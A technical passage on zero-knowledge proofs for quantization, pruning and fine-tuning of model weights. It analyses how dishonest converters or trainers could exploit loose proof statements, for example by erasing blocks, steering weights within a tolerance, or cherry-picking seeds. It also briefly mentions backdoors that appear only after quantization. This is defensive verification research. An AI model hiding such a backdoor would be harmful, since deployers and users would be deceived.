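In a format like Q8_0, the largest magnitude in each block determines the block's scale. The prover has to show that the claimed maximum m is at least as large as every magnitude in the block and equal to one of them. For two numbers x and y, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues use the equation (m − x)(m − y) = 0 and range checks on m − x and m − y. Repeating this along the block gives the largest magnitude among its 32 weights.

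The prover can also identify the largest weight by committing to its position in binary. Solberg warns that the circuit must check that each bit of the position is 0 or 1. For example, to select 3 or 5 with a bit z, the circuit computes 3(1 − z) + 5z. Without the check, the prover can set z = 2 and get 7, which is neither number.

Solberg's Sable already proves a small quantization step of this kind many times in each layer, but on activations rather than weights. Each row's scale must be the smallest power of two at which the whole row fits into 8-bit codes. If the largest activation in a row is 1,000, a scale of 8 is enough because codes up to 127 cover values up to just below 1,020. The prover shows that every value fits at 8 and that 1,000 would not fit at 4. Without the second proof, a prover could choose a scale of 64 and discard three bits of precision.

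### Turning BF16 weights into integers

These equations need integers, but source weights are floating-point numbers. Apart from its sign, a BF16 weight is an 8-bit integer times a power of two. For example, 0.875 is 224 × 2⁻⁸ and 0.15625 is 160 × 2⁻¹⁰. A lookup table can supply the sign, integer and exponent for each of the 65,536 possible bit patterns except infinities and other special values, so a checkpoint that contains one of those values has no valid proof.

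The weights in a block then need a common unit. BF16's range is too wide for one fixed unit, but a block needs only a small part of that range. In Q8_0, any weight smaller than 1/254 of the largest gets code 0. Exponents more than eight below the largest weight's therefore don't matter, and 16-bit integers are enough.

In units of 2⁻¹⁰, the two weights above are 896 and 160. If 0.875 is the largest in its block, the code for 0.15625 is 127 × 160 / 896, rounded. With a = 20,320 and c = 896, the equation becomes 41,536 = 1,792 × 23 + 320, so the code is 23, as in the earlier Q8_0 example. The prover needs one more rounding per block to show that the stored F16 scale is correct. It also needs a special case for blocks of zeros, because when c = 0 no remainder is allowed and even an honest prover would fail.

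ggml computes the same quotient in 32-bit floating point, with three roundings on the way. For BF16 source weights this rarely matters. Because each weight has only 8 significant bits, the quotient lies either exactly halfway between two codes or dozens of times further from the halfway point than those rounding errors can reach. Only exact ties can come out differently, and a small table could reproduce ggml's choice for them. A proof in exact integers could therefore cover existing Q8_0 files, provided that the model's weights had no more precision than BF16.

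Finally, the file packs two 4-bit codes into each byte. For example, the codes 11 and 5 are stored as 11 + 16 × 5 = 91. The prover shows that each byte equals the first code plus 16 times the second, and that both codes are between 0 and 15, so each byte can be split in only one way.

### Formats that search for a scale

Quantizers for Q4_K and similar formats try many scales and keep the best. Three statements about the result are natural to prove, and they differ greatly in how much choice they leave the prover.

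An *exact replay* proves the whole search. For every group of 32 weights, the prover commits to the codes for each of the 21 trial scales (37 with an importance matrix), the fitted lines and the resulting errors, and shows that the quantizer kept the trial with the lowest error. The prover can't skip any trial, because proving that one error is the lowest requires all the others. If T specifies every step in integers, the prover has no choice in the result, but such a T would be a new quantizer. Existing Q4_K files depend on how floating-point sums were rounded, so reproducing them exactly would mean proving those roundings too, which would take much more computation.

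A *nearest-code proof* skips the search. The prover commits to a scale for each block and shows that every code is the nearest one under that scale, which takes one rounding per weight. This doesn't prove that the quantization is correct, because the prover can choose any scale. For the eight example weights, whose largest magnitude is 0.875, a prover could commit to a scale of 2. Every weight is then less than half a step from zero, so the nearest code for all eight is 0. A dishonest converter could use this method to set every weight in any block to zero. In Q4_K, which also has a minimum for each sub-block, they could set all 32 weights in a sub-block to the same negative number.

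Less drastic choices are harder to notice. A format with an F16 scale in every block allows between 100 and 200 scales within 5% of the usual one, and many of them give different codes. The converter can try them all and pick whichever moves a particular weight in the desired direction.

An *error-bound proof* shows that each restored weight is within a stated distance of the source weight. The limit has to come from the source weights, for example as a fraction of the block's largest magnitude. Otherwise, a prover who could choose the scale would also choose the limit. The proof rules out erased blocks but permits codes that aren't the nearest. With a scale of 0.125 and a limit of 0.1, four of the eight example weights can take either of two codes, so 16 sets of codes pass. Over billions of weights, an attacker has many such small choices. Liu and Tsai's "hot" edit, which evaded their statistical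 tests, consisted of small changes of this kind.

A compromise is to prove that each weight is rounded to the nearest code and that the block's total squared error is no larger than a simple fixed scale would give. In the earlier example, dividing the range into 15 equal steps gave a total squared error of 0.0031. Setting all eight weights to zero gives 1.60, so it would fail this check. The proof needs only two roundings per weight, but the prover can still choose any scale whose error is no larger than the fixed scale's.

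| Proof | Roundings per weight | What the prover can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | About 22, or 38 with an importance matrix | Nothing |
| Nearest code | 1 | Any scale, including one that erases the block |
| Nearest code with error limit | 2 | Any scale at least as good as the fixed one |
| Error bound | None, only comparisons | Any code within the limit, for every weight |

Only the exact replay gives the same assurance as a successful re-derivation. The others may be good enough against bugs.

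### Pruning

Pruning by magnitude is easier to prove than quantization because it needs only comparisons. BF16 makes it easier still, because the 15 bits other than the sign bit, read as an integer, increase with the weight's magnitude. The prover can therefore compare magnitudes without decoding the weights.

For the 2:4 pattern, the prover commits to four mask bits for each group of four weights. The prover then shows that each bit is 0 or 1, that the four bits add up to 2, and that each output weight is the source weight times its bit. The prover must also show that both surviving weights are larger than both removed ones, which takes four comparisons per group, or one per weight.

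Ties need a rule, such as keeping the weight that comes first. The prover can build the rule into the numbers by comparing

kᵢ = 4|xᵢ| + 3 − i

where i is the position from 0 to 3 and |xᵢ| is the 15-bit integer. Magnitudes of 5, 3, 3 and 1 become 23, 14, 13 and 4. All four numbers are now different, and the first two weights survive. If the prover compared 5, 3, 3 and 1 directly, either of the middle weights could survive.

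To prove that half the weights across a whole tensor were pruned, the prover commits to a cutoff, shows that every remaining weight is above it and every removed weight is below it, and proves that the mask bits add up to the right number. The cutoff must also include a position to break ties.

### Methods that use calibration text

Wanda, SparseGPT, GPTQ and AWQ all depend on activations. The prover must commit to the calibration text, prove that running the model on it produces the stated activations, and then prove the conversion. Proving the activations requires a proof of inference for every passage of text, and in GPTQ the earlier layers must already be quantized during that inference. The activations must also come from exact integer arithmetic. If the converter computed them in BF16 on a GPU, the proof would cover slightly different activations, and some of the codes could change.

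GPTQ and SparseGPT also invert a large matrix H. Computing an inverse inside a proof takes much more computation than checking one, so the prover supplies a matrix G and shows that H times G is the identity matrix. A verifier can check a matrix product by multiplying both sides by a random vector. This takes far less work than multiplying the matrices, and a wrong product nearly always fails the test. Sable checks all its matrix products with a related test called the sumcheck protocol.

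Division in a finite field doesn't produce fractions, so the prover works with scaled integers and allows a small error. For the two inputs in the earlier GPTQ example, H has the rows (10, 9) and (9, 10) in tenths. A good approximate inverse, in hundredths, has the rows (526, −474) and (−474, 526). Their product has 994 on the diagonal and −6 elsewhere, while an exact inverse would give 1,000 and 0. A range check confirms that no entry is off by more than, say, 10. Slightly different matrices also pass this check, and using one could change the code for a weight that is almost halfway between two codes. An exact procedure must therefore also specify how to round each entry of G.

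GPTQ's chain of adjustments looks as if it would be hard to prove, because each rounding depends on all the earlier ones in the row. But the prover has already run the algorithm and can commit to all the intermediate values at once. Let A be the matrix of weights just before each was rounded, and E the matrix of rounding errors. Then

A = W + E·L

where L is a triangular matrix that follows from H⁻¹. In the example, the entry in L is 0.9, the factor that carried the first weight's error over to the second. The prover needs one such equation for each layer and one rounding per weight. CAP, a pruning method that Maheri and colleagues use, scores and adjusts weights much as SparseGPT does, so the same parts would serve. Their other method, RD_PRUNE, fine-tunes the pruned model on about a thousand samples, and proving that would take a proof of training.

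For GGUF's importance matrix, a proof can reasonably skip the calibration passes and treat the matrix as an input that the converter commits to, because it only influences which scale the search selects. Doing the same with GPTQ's H would be dangerous. Suppose the converter invents an H in which the two inputs have mean squares of 101 and 1 and the mean of their product is 10. The entry in L is then 10, and the first weight's error of 0.4 moves the second weight from 1.3 to 5.3, which is completely wrong even though all the equations hold.

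AWQ has a similar weakness. The prover could commit to a factor for each column and prove only that the multiplied weights were rounded correctly. A factor of 0.001 would shrink a column's weights until they all rounded to zero. The prover also has to show that the factors came from the activations and that each was the best of the 20 or so candidates.

### An estimate for 7 billion weights

Most of the computation in these proofs goes into lookups and committing to intermediate values. Reading a BF16 weight takes about one lookup, and aligning its exponent takes another. Each rounding takes about three lookups, two to bound the remainder and one for the code. Sable, which needs roughly one committed value per lookup, makes 1.08 × 10¹¹ lookups in a proof that takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU. If a conversion proof ran at that rate, 7 billion weights would take the following times.

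| What is proved | Lookups per weight | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| 2:4 pruning by magnitude | 2 | 12 seconds |
| Nearest 4-bit code, or error bound | 5 | 30 seconds |
| 8-bit codes with the scale from the maximum | 6 | 36 seconds |
| Nearest 4-bit code with error limit | 10 | 1 minute |
| Exact replay of a 21-scale search in integers | 69 | 7 minutes |
| Exact replay of a 37-scale search in integers | 117 | 12 minutes |

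These estimates are probably too low. The sums in a scale search overflow Sable's 31-bit field, so the prover would have to split them into pieces. Sable's proofs also aren't zero-knowledge, and hiding the weights would add work. According to Solberg, Anthropic's FlashProve, which does hide the weights, takes 2,324 seconds to commit to a model with 400.7 billion weights. Scaled down proportionally, that is about 40 seconds for 7 billion. The older system zkLLM takes 986 seconds for 13 billion, which scales to nearly nine minutes for 7 billion.

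Proving the conversion seems likely to take less computation than proving inference. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388.3 seconds for zkLLM to prove a single inference with Llama-2-7B. A proof of inference must cover the computation for every token, while a proof of simple quantization handles each weight once. The developer also needs only one quantization proof for each served file.

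Calibration takes the longest to prove. The GPTQ paper used 128 passages of 2,048 tokens. If zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to prove each passage, the calibration passes alone would take almost 14 hours. A prover as fast as Sable might need less than half an hour.

The choice of commitment also affects how long the proof takes. If the developer has published only an ordinary hash of the source weights, the prover has to recompute it inside the proof. Solberg measured 1.3 microseconds for each step of the hash function BLAKE3, and each step processes 64 bytes. That comes to about five minutes for 14 GB of source weights, longer than most of the conversions in the table. A developer who plans to prove a conversion should therefore publish a polynomial commitment to the weights along with the hash.

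### Running the quantizer in a virtual machine

All of this requires a custom circuit for each format. A zero-knowledge virtual machine avoids that by proving the execution of an ordinary compiled program, instruction by instruction. The developer could compile llama.cpp's quantizer for one and prove that the program with a certain hash turned the committed source weights into the committed served file. This would establish the same claim as trusted hardware, without requiring trust in the hardware. The virtual machine also fixes the build environment, so the output is unique. When a new version of llama.cpp is released, the developer only has to recompile the quantizer.

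The drawback is the number of instructions. Many of these machines have only integer instructions, so the compiler replaces every floating-point operation with a routine of perhaps 50 instructions. Q8_0 needs around five floating-point operations per weight, which makes 250 instructions per weight, or 1.75 × 10¹² for 7 billion weights. At an assumed ten million proved instructions per second, the proof would take two days. The search in Q4_K needs perhaps 200 floating-point operations per weight, so its proof would take about 80 days.

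These figures are rough, and built-in support for floating point could reduce them considerably. Because Q4_K superblocks are independent, a hundred machines could also share the work and finish the 80-day proof in less than a day. For a quantizer that changes often, or a format that few people use, this approach may still be cheaper than paying specialists to design a circuit and verify that its range checks are complete.

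## Fixed-point arithmetic inside proofs of training

A proof of conversion starts from the source weights, usually in BF16, but nearly all existing proofs of training end with a commitment to integers. Whether the two proofs can be joined depends on the arithmetic the developer trained in and on the order in which the converter rounded the results.

### One training step in integers

To add two floating-point numbers, a processor compares their exponents, shifts one number until the digits line up, adds, and rounds the sum. In a finite field, the addition is easy, but comparing, shifting and rounding all need range checks or lookups, and a training step contains billions of additions. Fixed-point numbers already share a unit, so adding them takes one field addition. They also need fewer roundings. A sum of 4,096 products, a common size in language models, can involve 8,191 roundings in floating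 point, while a fixed-point prover can compute the exact sum and round once.

A model with a single weight can illustrate a whole training step. It predicts w·x, and training moves w to bring the prediction closer to a target y. Let w = 0.437, x = 1.234 and y = 0.8, with a learning rate of 0.01. In units of 1/1,000, these become 437, 1,234, 800 and 10.

1. The trainer multiplies weight and input: 437 × 1,234 = 539,258. This product is in millionths, so the trainer divides it by 1,000 and rounds. The prediction is 539.
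2. The error is 539 − 800 = −261.
3. For half the squared error, the gradient is the error times the input: −261 × 1,234 = −322,074, which rescales to −322.
4. Multiplying by the learning rate gives −3,220, which rescales to −3.
5. The trainer subtracts this from the weight: 437 + 3 = 440.

Exact arithmetic would give 0.4402. The prover has to justify three roundings, each with the rounding constraint from the previous section. Everything else is plain field arithmetic. The rounding rule affects the result, because if the trainer rounded down, −3.22 would become −4 and the new weight would be 441.

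### Updates that round to zero

With a learning rate of 0.001 instead of 0.01, step 4 gives −322, or −0.322 after rescaling, which rounds to 0. The weight stays at 437. Repeating the step changes nothing, because the inputs are the same. In exact arithmetic, a thousand such steps would raise the weight to about 0.60.

In general, for a scale S (the number of units in 1), a learning rate η and a gradient g, rounding to nearest erases the update whenever

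η·|g| < 1 / (2S)

The learning rate can also round to zero. A rate of 0.0001, common in fine-tuning language models, is 0.41 units at a scale of 2¹², so it rounds to zero and the model learns nothing. At 2¹⁶ it is 6.55 units and rounds to 7, almost 7% too high. A trainer can avoid both problems by storing weights and learning rates in finer units than the activations, but the prover then needs wider range checks.

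### The first provers

*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses a scale of 2¹⁶ and keeps every number between −32,768 and 32,768 so that it fits in a 32-bit integer. The prover rescales a product by dropping its last 16 bits and adding the highest dropped bit, which rounds to nearest. For example, dropping the last 16 bits of 100,000 leaves 1, with a remainder of 34,464. The remainder is more than half of 65,536, so the highest dropped bit is 1 and the result is 2. If a number left the permitted range, even an honest trainer could not complete the proof, but this never happened in the paper's experiments.

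zkDL reports proving times for a network with 10 million weights that classifies small images, trained in batches of 64. Proving the operations one after another, in reverse order, took 49 seconds per training step. But in zkDL the prover commits to the values on both sides of each activation function, so it can handle different layers and steps together. Combining 1,024 steps reduced the time to 0.86 seconds per step on one A100 GPU. The network used a squared-error loss, which avoids the exponentials and divisions of softmax, the function that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities.

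ZKAudit (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) handles softmax, where fixed-point division can cause large rounding errors. In the paper's example, numbers are stored in units of 1/1,000, and two exponentials are stored as 500 and 1,000, which sum to 1,500. The correct probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3, but dividing 500 and 1,000 by 1,500 and rounding gives 0 and 1, which represent 0 and 0.001. ZKAudit first multiplies the exponentials by the scale, so that 500,000 / 1,500 gives 333 and 1,000,000 / 1,500 gives 667, which represent 0.333 and 0.667. Training failed without ZKAudit's version of softmax.

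ZKAudit also lets the trainer choose the scale. The table shows Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' proving times for one training step on a single image with MobileNet v2, a small image classifier. The middle column follows from the formula above.

| Scale | Smallest gradient that changes a weight, at a learning rate of 0.01 | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| 2¹² | 0.012 | 47.5 s |
| 2¹³ | 0.0061 | 87.8 s |
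| 2¹⁴ | 0.0031 | 167.0 s |
| 2¹⁵ | 0.0015 | 328.3 s |

Each extra bit of precision nearly doubles the proving time because it doubles the size of the lookup tables. Verification takes about 10 milliseconds at every scale.

At 2¹⁵, the fine-tuned classifiers were almost as accurate as those from ordinary F32 training: 38.5% against 39.0% on skin diseases, 79.7% against 80.4% on flowers, and 49.8% against 50.4% on cars. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated that proving a whole fine-tuning run could cost as little as $282 with an accuracy loss of at most one percentage point.

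Rounding to nearest instead of rounding down raised the accuracy of three MobileNet models on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, by 9.6 to 11.3 percentage points. The smallest model improved from 59.1% to 70.4%. This test measured the effect on inference, using networks that were already trained. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues inferred that rounding down would also harm fine-tuning, which is plausible given how small the updates are.

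Kaizen, the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, takes 22 minutes to prove each training step of the classifier VGG-11 with a batch size of 16. That is over a thousand times as long as zkDL takes, although the networks differ. Kaizen's advantage is in verification. Over a million steps, zkDL's commitments would grow to 8.7 GB, and checking its proofs would take about two days. Kaizen's proof would still be 1.36 MB and take 103 milliseconds to check. However, producing it would take 42 years, compared with ten days for zkDL.

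### Fine-tuning proofs since 2025

Newer systems handle language models and still use fixed-point arithmetic. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), since renamed VeriLoRA, proves LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains two small matrices B and A, whose product is added to W. It uses lookup tables with 2¹⁶ entries. Softmax needs a much finer scale, about 2⁶⁴, which no single table could cover, so the system splits each input into five digits and looks up each digit separately. In decimal, for example, e^(−3.47) is e^(−3) × e^(−0.4) × e^(−0.07), so three tables of ten entries can replace one table of a thousand. Extra precision then requires only a few more lookups, whereas a single table would double in size with every added bit.

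Proving a step on one training example took two to four minutes, and computing the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Liao and colleagues measured time and memory but did not test whether the fine-tuned models were as good as ones trained in floating point.

Their description of rounding is also inconsistent. They define the quotient in their activation function as rounded down, but they require the remainder to lie between −ζ/2 and ζ/2, where ζ is the divisor. For 17 divided by 10, rounding down leaves a remainder of 7, which is outside that range, while rounding to the nearest integer gives 2 with a remainder of −3, which is within it. Anyone who reimplemented the system from the definition alone would compute different integers.

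Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, report 17 to 31 seconds per step for LoRA with sequences of 2,048 tokens. Fixed-point arithmetic and the other approximations raised perplexity by 2–3%. This loss in quality is small, but it is a clear sign that the proved model differs from the one ordinary training would have produced.

Zero-knowledge virtual machines can run floating-point code, but *Computational Attestations of Polynomial Integrity Towards Verifiable Back-Propagation* (Ray and El Jazmi, 2025) uses fixed-point decimals in one because floating point would have taken more computation to prove. A few recent designs keep BF16 and prove its roundings directly.

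### If the developer trained in fixed point

When the training run used fixed-point numbers, the committed integers are the checkpoint, and the developer can write them to an F32 file without loss. F32 has 24 significant bits, enough for every multiple of 1/65,536 below 256, and language-model weights are nearly always far smaller. A verifier can convert the F32 file back to integers and compare them with the commitment.

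A proof of conversion can also use the committed integers directly, which avoids the lookup that decodes a BF16 weight. But the result might not match the file that ggml would write. Unlike BF16 weights, weights with 16 or more significant bits can be so close to halfway between two codes, without being exact ties, that ggml's rounding errors change the resulting code.

LoRA adds another conversion, because publishers often merge the trained matrices, A and B, into the base model before quantizing it. Near 0.1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0005 apart. If fine-tuning changes such a weight by 0.0002 and the publisher merges in BF16, the sum rounds back to the original weight. A proof of training that covers only A and B would still be valid, even though the merged model has lost the change. The publisher can avoid the loss by merging in F32 or by serving the two matrices separately.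 The conversion record should include whether and how the matrices were merged.

### If the developer trained in BF16

Most developers train in floating point, which GPUs handle much faster than wide integers. They could get a proof by repeating the run in fixed point, but it would cover the weights from the repeated run rather than the weights being served.

The fixed-point computation in a proof of training rounds at different places than the original BF16 run, so it ends with different integers than an exact integer copy of the BF16 checkpoint contains. Storing the weights as integers rarely causes the mismatch. Every BF16 number of magnitude 1/512 or more is an exact multiple of 1/65,536, and a finer unit covers smaller ones, so it is easy to commit to an exact copy.

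### The order of conversions

Even a developer who trained in fixed point can get two different served files from the same integers. One example is the weight 28,650 / 65,536 (about 0.43716), quantized with a 4-bit block scale of 0.125.

| Route | Value before quantization | Divided by 0.125 | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly to 4 bits | 0.43716 | 3.497 | 3 |
| To BF16, then to 4 bits | 0.4375 | 3.5 | 4 |
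| To F16, then to 4 bits | 0.43726 | 3.498 | 3 |

In this range, BF16 numbers are 128 units apart, so the cast moves the weight from 28,650 to 28,672 units. That is exactly halfway between codes 3 and 4, and both common tie rules round it to 4. F16 numbers are only 16 units apart, so the cast to F16 leaves the weight below the halfway point.

This is called double rounding. If the block scale stays the same, it affects 64 of every 8,192 fixed-point integers that represent values between 0.25 and 0.5, or about 0.8%. In a real conversion, the cast can also change a block's largest weight, and with it the block scale, which can change any code in the block.

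All three routes are legitimate, but a verifier who recomputes the conversion by one route will reject an honest file made by another. The statement to be proved must therefore list every cast in order, rather than say only that the file was "quantized from the proved weights". With llama.cpp's usual 16-bit intermediate file, there are two casts to list.

### Proving that two sets of weights are close

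If the developer trained in BF16 and proved a separate fixed-point run, no sequence of casts converts one run's weights into the other's. The developer could instead prove that the two sets of weights differ by at most some small amount ε. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) presents a proof of this kind, designed to limit how far fine-tuning can move a model from its base. The same kind of proof could compare the proved weights with the deployed ones.

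The proof limits the norm of the difference, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between weights. The prover first commits to both sets of weights. Each difference is then multiplied by +1 or −1 at random, and the prover shows that the total is below a threshold. For differences of 3 and −4, whose norm is 5, the signs (+, +) give −1 and (+, −) give 7. The squared total, averaged over all choices of signs, equals the squared norm, which is 25 in this example, so repeated small totals suggest a small norm.

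The method has two weaknesses for this purpose. The first is that its limit on weight changes, ε, would have to be large. Casting 7 billion weights of around 0.1 to BF16 changes each by about 0.00014 on average, for a total change with a norm of about 12. A limit of ε = 12 would also let an attacker change only a single embedding row of 1,536 weights by 0.3 each, three times their size.

The second weakness is in the parameters. For ε = 12 and an error probability of one in a million, Shang and colleagues' formula gives only one random total. If an attacker changes two weights by the same amount, however large, the changes cancel half the time. Using many totals would prevent this, but the threshold is also more than five times ε, so a difference of twice ε spread over many weights would usually pass. Their theorem states a much tighter limit, but the proof sketch uses an upper bound on the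 chance of a large total where it needs a lower bound.

Limiting the difference in each weight, as in the error-bound proof from the previous section, is safer. The prover can show, for example, that no deployed weight differs by more than 0.0003 from the corresponding weight produced by the stated training procedure. If the deployed weights are simply the proved weights cast to BF16, the developer can instead prove the cast exactly, with no tolerance.

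### Why separate training runs drift apart

A limit as small as 0.0003 will often be impossible for two separate runs to meet. Each gradient depends on the current weights, so a rounding difference in one step changes the next gradient, and the difference can grow.

Suppose a model has one weight and the loss (w² − 1)² / 4, which is lowest at w = 1 and w = −1. The gradient is w³ − w. Two runs with a learning rate of 0.1 reach weights of 0.001 and −0.001 because they rounded differently. Near zero, each step multiplies the weight by about 1.1, so the runs move away from each other. After about 100 steps, one weight is close to 1 and the other is close to −1, so they differ by about 2 even though both runs have equally low loss.

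Real networks have billions of weights and many directions in which the loss curves downwards like this. Growth of 0.1% per step multiplies a difference by about 22,000 over 10,000 steps. A difference of half a unit at a scale of 2¹⁶ would grow to 0.17, which is larger than most weights in a language model. Differences shrink in other directions, so the distance is hard to predict, but a developer can't assume it will stay small.

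The prover could instead follow the BF16 run step by step and show that each new set of weights is within a small tolerance of the correct update from the previous set. The last commitment would then match the deployed weights. But a dishonest trainer could use the whole tolerance to push a weight in the same direction at every step. With a tolerance of 1/65,536, the weight could move by 0.15 over 10,000 steps while every step stayed within the tolerance.

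Some simpler models don't have this problem. If the loss is convex, with a single lowest point and no downward curves, the developer can prove that the deployed weights are close to the optimum, however they were trained. Tan, Gascón and colleagues, in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, use the inequality

‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖ / λ

where w* is the optimum, ∇L(w) is the gradient at the deployed weights, and λ is the strength of a standard penalty on large weights. If the gradient has norm 0.001 and λ is 0.25, the weights are within 0.004 of the optimum. The proof uses fixed-point numbers but tracks a lower and an upper limit for each value. For example, 0.1 lies between 6,553 and 6,554 units of 1/65,536. Rounding can therefore make the proved distance too large but never too small.

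The tests used logistic regression and support vector machines, two classical methods for sorting data into classes. Ordinary language-model training isn't convex, so the inequality doesn't apply to it.

The same paper shows that a dishonest trainer could flip up to 13.4% of a model's confident predictions by training with 1,000 different random seeds and picking among the results. A proof of training would accept each run. The trainer could exploit the choice of scale and rounding rule in the same way, so the parties should fix both before training starts.

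### Close weights and different behaviour

Even when two language models have nearly identical weights, we can infer little about how similarly they will behave. Tan, Gascón and colleagues can bound the difference in predictions because their models have a known constant K such that if the weights differ by at most ε, the outputs differ by at most K·ε.

For a deep network, K is usually too large to be useful. If each of 32 layers could double a disturbance, the worst case would be growth by a factor of 4.3 billion. Most disturbances grow far less, but a proof has to cover the worst case. A tiny change in scores can also change which token a language model picks. If two candidate tokens score 10.00 and 9.99, a shift of 0.02 in one score can reverse their order, and every later token is then generated from different text.

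An attacker can look for the small changes that matter most. Backdoors that appear only after quantization, for example, rely on differences no larger than ordinary rounding errors. Shang and colleagues therefore say that their proofs don't guarantee benign behaviour and that models still need safety evaluations. A developer could also prove a test score, as Liang and colleagues do, but the proof would have to cover the deployed weights.

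## Proving floating-point arithmetic directly

A developer who trained in BF16 could avoid a separate fixed-point run by proving the roundings that the original run performed. The proof would then end with a commitment to the deployed checkpoint itself. The obstacle is the amount of computation, because every floating-point operation involves decisions that a fixed-point operation doesn't.

### One multiplication and one addition

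Apart from its sign, a normal BF16 number is an integer from 128 to 255 times a power of two. To multiply 201 × 2⁻⁸ by 173 × 2⁻⁸, a processor multiplies the integers and adds the exponents, which gives 34,773 × 2⁻¹⁶. That integer has 16 bits and BF16 keeps eight, so the processor divides it by 256, rounds the result to 136, and adds 8 to the exponent, which gives 136 × 2⁻⁸.

A fixed-point prover always divides by the same number, but in floating-point arithmetic the divisor depends on the secret inputs. The product of 150 and 180 is 27,000, which has only 15 bits, so the processor divides by 128 and rounds to 211. Dividing by 256 would give 105 and lose a bit of precision. The prover therefore has to supply the divisor and show that it brings the quotient into the range from 128 to 255, a step called normalization. Rounding can then push the result out of range. For example, dividing 181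 × 181 = 32,761 by 128 gives 256 after rounding, so the result becomes 128 and the exponent increases by one.

The two numbers in an addition usually have different exponents. To add 173 × 2⁻¹² to 201 × 2⁻⁸, the processor rewrites the larger number as 3,216 × 2⁻¹², gets a sum of 3,389 × 2⁻¹², and rounds it to 212 × 2⁻⁸. The prover has to show which exponent is larger, that the factor of 16 matches the difference between the exponents, where the leading bit of the sum is, and that the rounding is correct. Subtraction can move the leading bit a long way. For example, 201 minus 200 leaves 1, which becomes 128 with the exponent lowered by seven. If the exponents are very far apart, the smaller number disappears from the sum but can still break a tie.

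Special values need their own rules. Zero has no leading 1, so it can't be normalized. The smallest numbers have fewer significant bits than the rest, results that are too large become infinity, and undefined results become "not a number". A processor can branch to the case that applies, but a circuit consists of fixed equations, so it includes every case for every operation and uses secret bits to select the correct result.

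GPUs usually multiply BF16 numbers and add the products in F32. A BF16 significand has 8 bits, so the product of two has at most 16 bits and fits in F32's 24-bit significand. The multiplication therefore needs no rounding unless the result falls outside F32's range, and nearly all the rounding in a matrix product happens in the additions.

### Proving a small relative error

The standard way to prove these steps exactly is to turn them into logic gates that work on single bits. One such circuit needs 2,456 gates for a 32-bit addition and 8,854 for a multiplication, according to Garg, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Succinct Zero Knowledge for Floating Point Computations*. They avoid most of this by leaving out the rounding rule. The prover computes with ordinary floating-point operations and then shows, for each operation g with inputs a and b, that the result c satisfies

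|c − g(a, b)| ≤ δ · |g(a, b)|

where g(a, b) is the exact value and δ is roughly the largest relative error that correct rounding can cause. For BF16, δ would be 1/256. Take 240 × 247 = 59,280, which is 231.56 after division by 256. Correct rounding gives 232, but 231 also passes, because its error of 0.56 is below the limit of 0.90.

The inequality still needs a range check, which Garg and colleagues base on Legendre's three-square theorem instead of splitting numbers into bits. An integer z is positive exactly when 4z − 3 is the sum of three squares. For z = 5, 4z − 3 is 17, so the prover supplies 4, 1 and 0, because 16 + 1 + 0 = 17. If z is zero or negative, 4z − 3 is negative and can't be a sum of squares. The system also has to stop the squares from wrapping around in the finite field.

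| Method for 32-bit numbers | Size per addition | Size per multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rounding with logic gates | 2,456 | 8,854 |
| Relative error, splitting numbers into bits | 296 | 207 |
| Relative error with three squares | 89 | 35 |

Garg and colleagues estimate that their prover would be about 57 times as fast as one that follows the floating-point standard exactly, or 236 times for 64-bit numbers. Its proofs would be twice as large.

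They also argue that the looser rule weakens security only slightly, because the inputs are secret and a dishonest prover could already choose ones with the worst possible rounding errors. This argument is weaker for a proof of training, where the trainer has already committed to the data and the initial weights, and exact rounding would leave the trainer nothing to choose. With δ = 1/256, roughly half of all BF16 operations would have two acceptable results, and a dishonest trainer could use these choices to steer the weights.

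### What ZIP proves

*Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (Riasi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents ZIP, a system that combines exact rounding with a relative-error check. ZIP proves inference in double precision, a 64-bit format with 53 significant bits. For the linear layers, it uses floating-point circuits that follow the rounding rules of the IEEE 754 standard. Ernstberger and colleagues (2025) built these circuits to prove facts about a person's location without revealing it.

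Activation functions are much harder to prove this way. GeLU, which many language models use, would take 6.8 million constraints for a single value if the prover built it from exact additions, multiplications and square roots. In ZIP, the server computes GeLU in ordinary double precision and passes the result to the next layer. The prover then evaluates a polynomial from a small public table and shows that the server's value is close to the polynomial's. This takes 5,830 constraints.

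The allowed difference between the values depends on the function, and is 0.09% for ELU and SeLU but 9% for GeLU. If the polynomial for GeLU gives 1.00, a dishonest server could continue with anything from 0.91 to 1.09. Riasi and colleagues describe their method as having no loss of precision, which is true only if the server is honest. In their security theorem, they also treat an accepted output as exactly the model's output, but this check can't guarantee that.

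The experiments used small models: the digit classifier LeNet-5, a miniature version of the language model BERT, and a network with about 250,000 weights that estimates age from photographs. The age estimates were off by 6.15 years on average. Replacing the activation function with a polynomial approximation raised the error by 2–5%, and using fixed-point arithmetic also raised it.

Language models would need far more constraints. GPT-2 Small evaluates GeLU 36,864 times per token. ZIP needs roughly 4,600 constraints per value in a large batch, so the activations alone would take about 170 million constraints per token. BF16 makes this part easier because it has only 65,536 bit patterns, so a lookup table can list the exact output for each.

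### Floating point against integers

Yoon and colleagues compared floating-point and integer arithmetic on the seven linear projections in one of Qwen2.5-14B's 48 blocks. Each projection multiplies a token's activations by a weight matrix. For floating point, they used the circuits of Ernstberger and colleagues. For integers, they used a prover called DeepProve with 16-bit weights and activations.

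| Computation for one token | Floating point | Integers |
|---|---|---|
| Eight output columns, 5,120 inputs | 19.0 s | 1.1 s |
| Eight output columns, 13,824 inputs | 42.4 s | 1.4 s |
| All seven projections | 33.87 hours (extrapolated) | 95.46 s |

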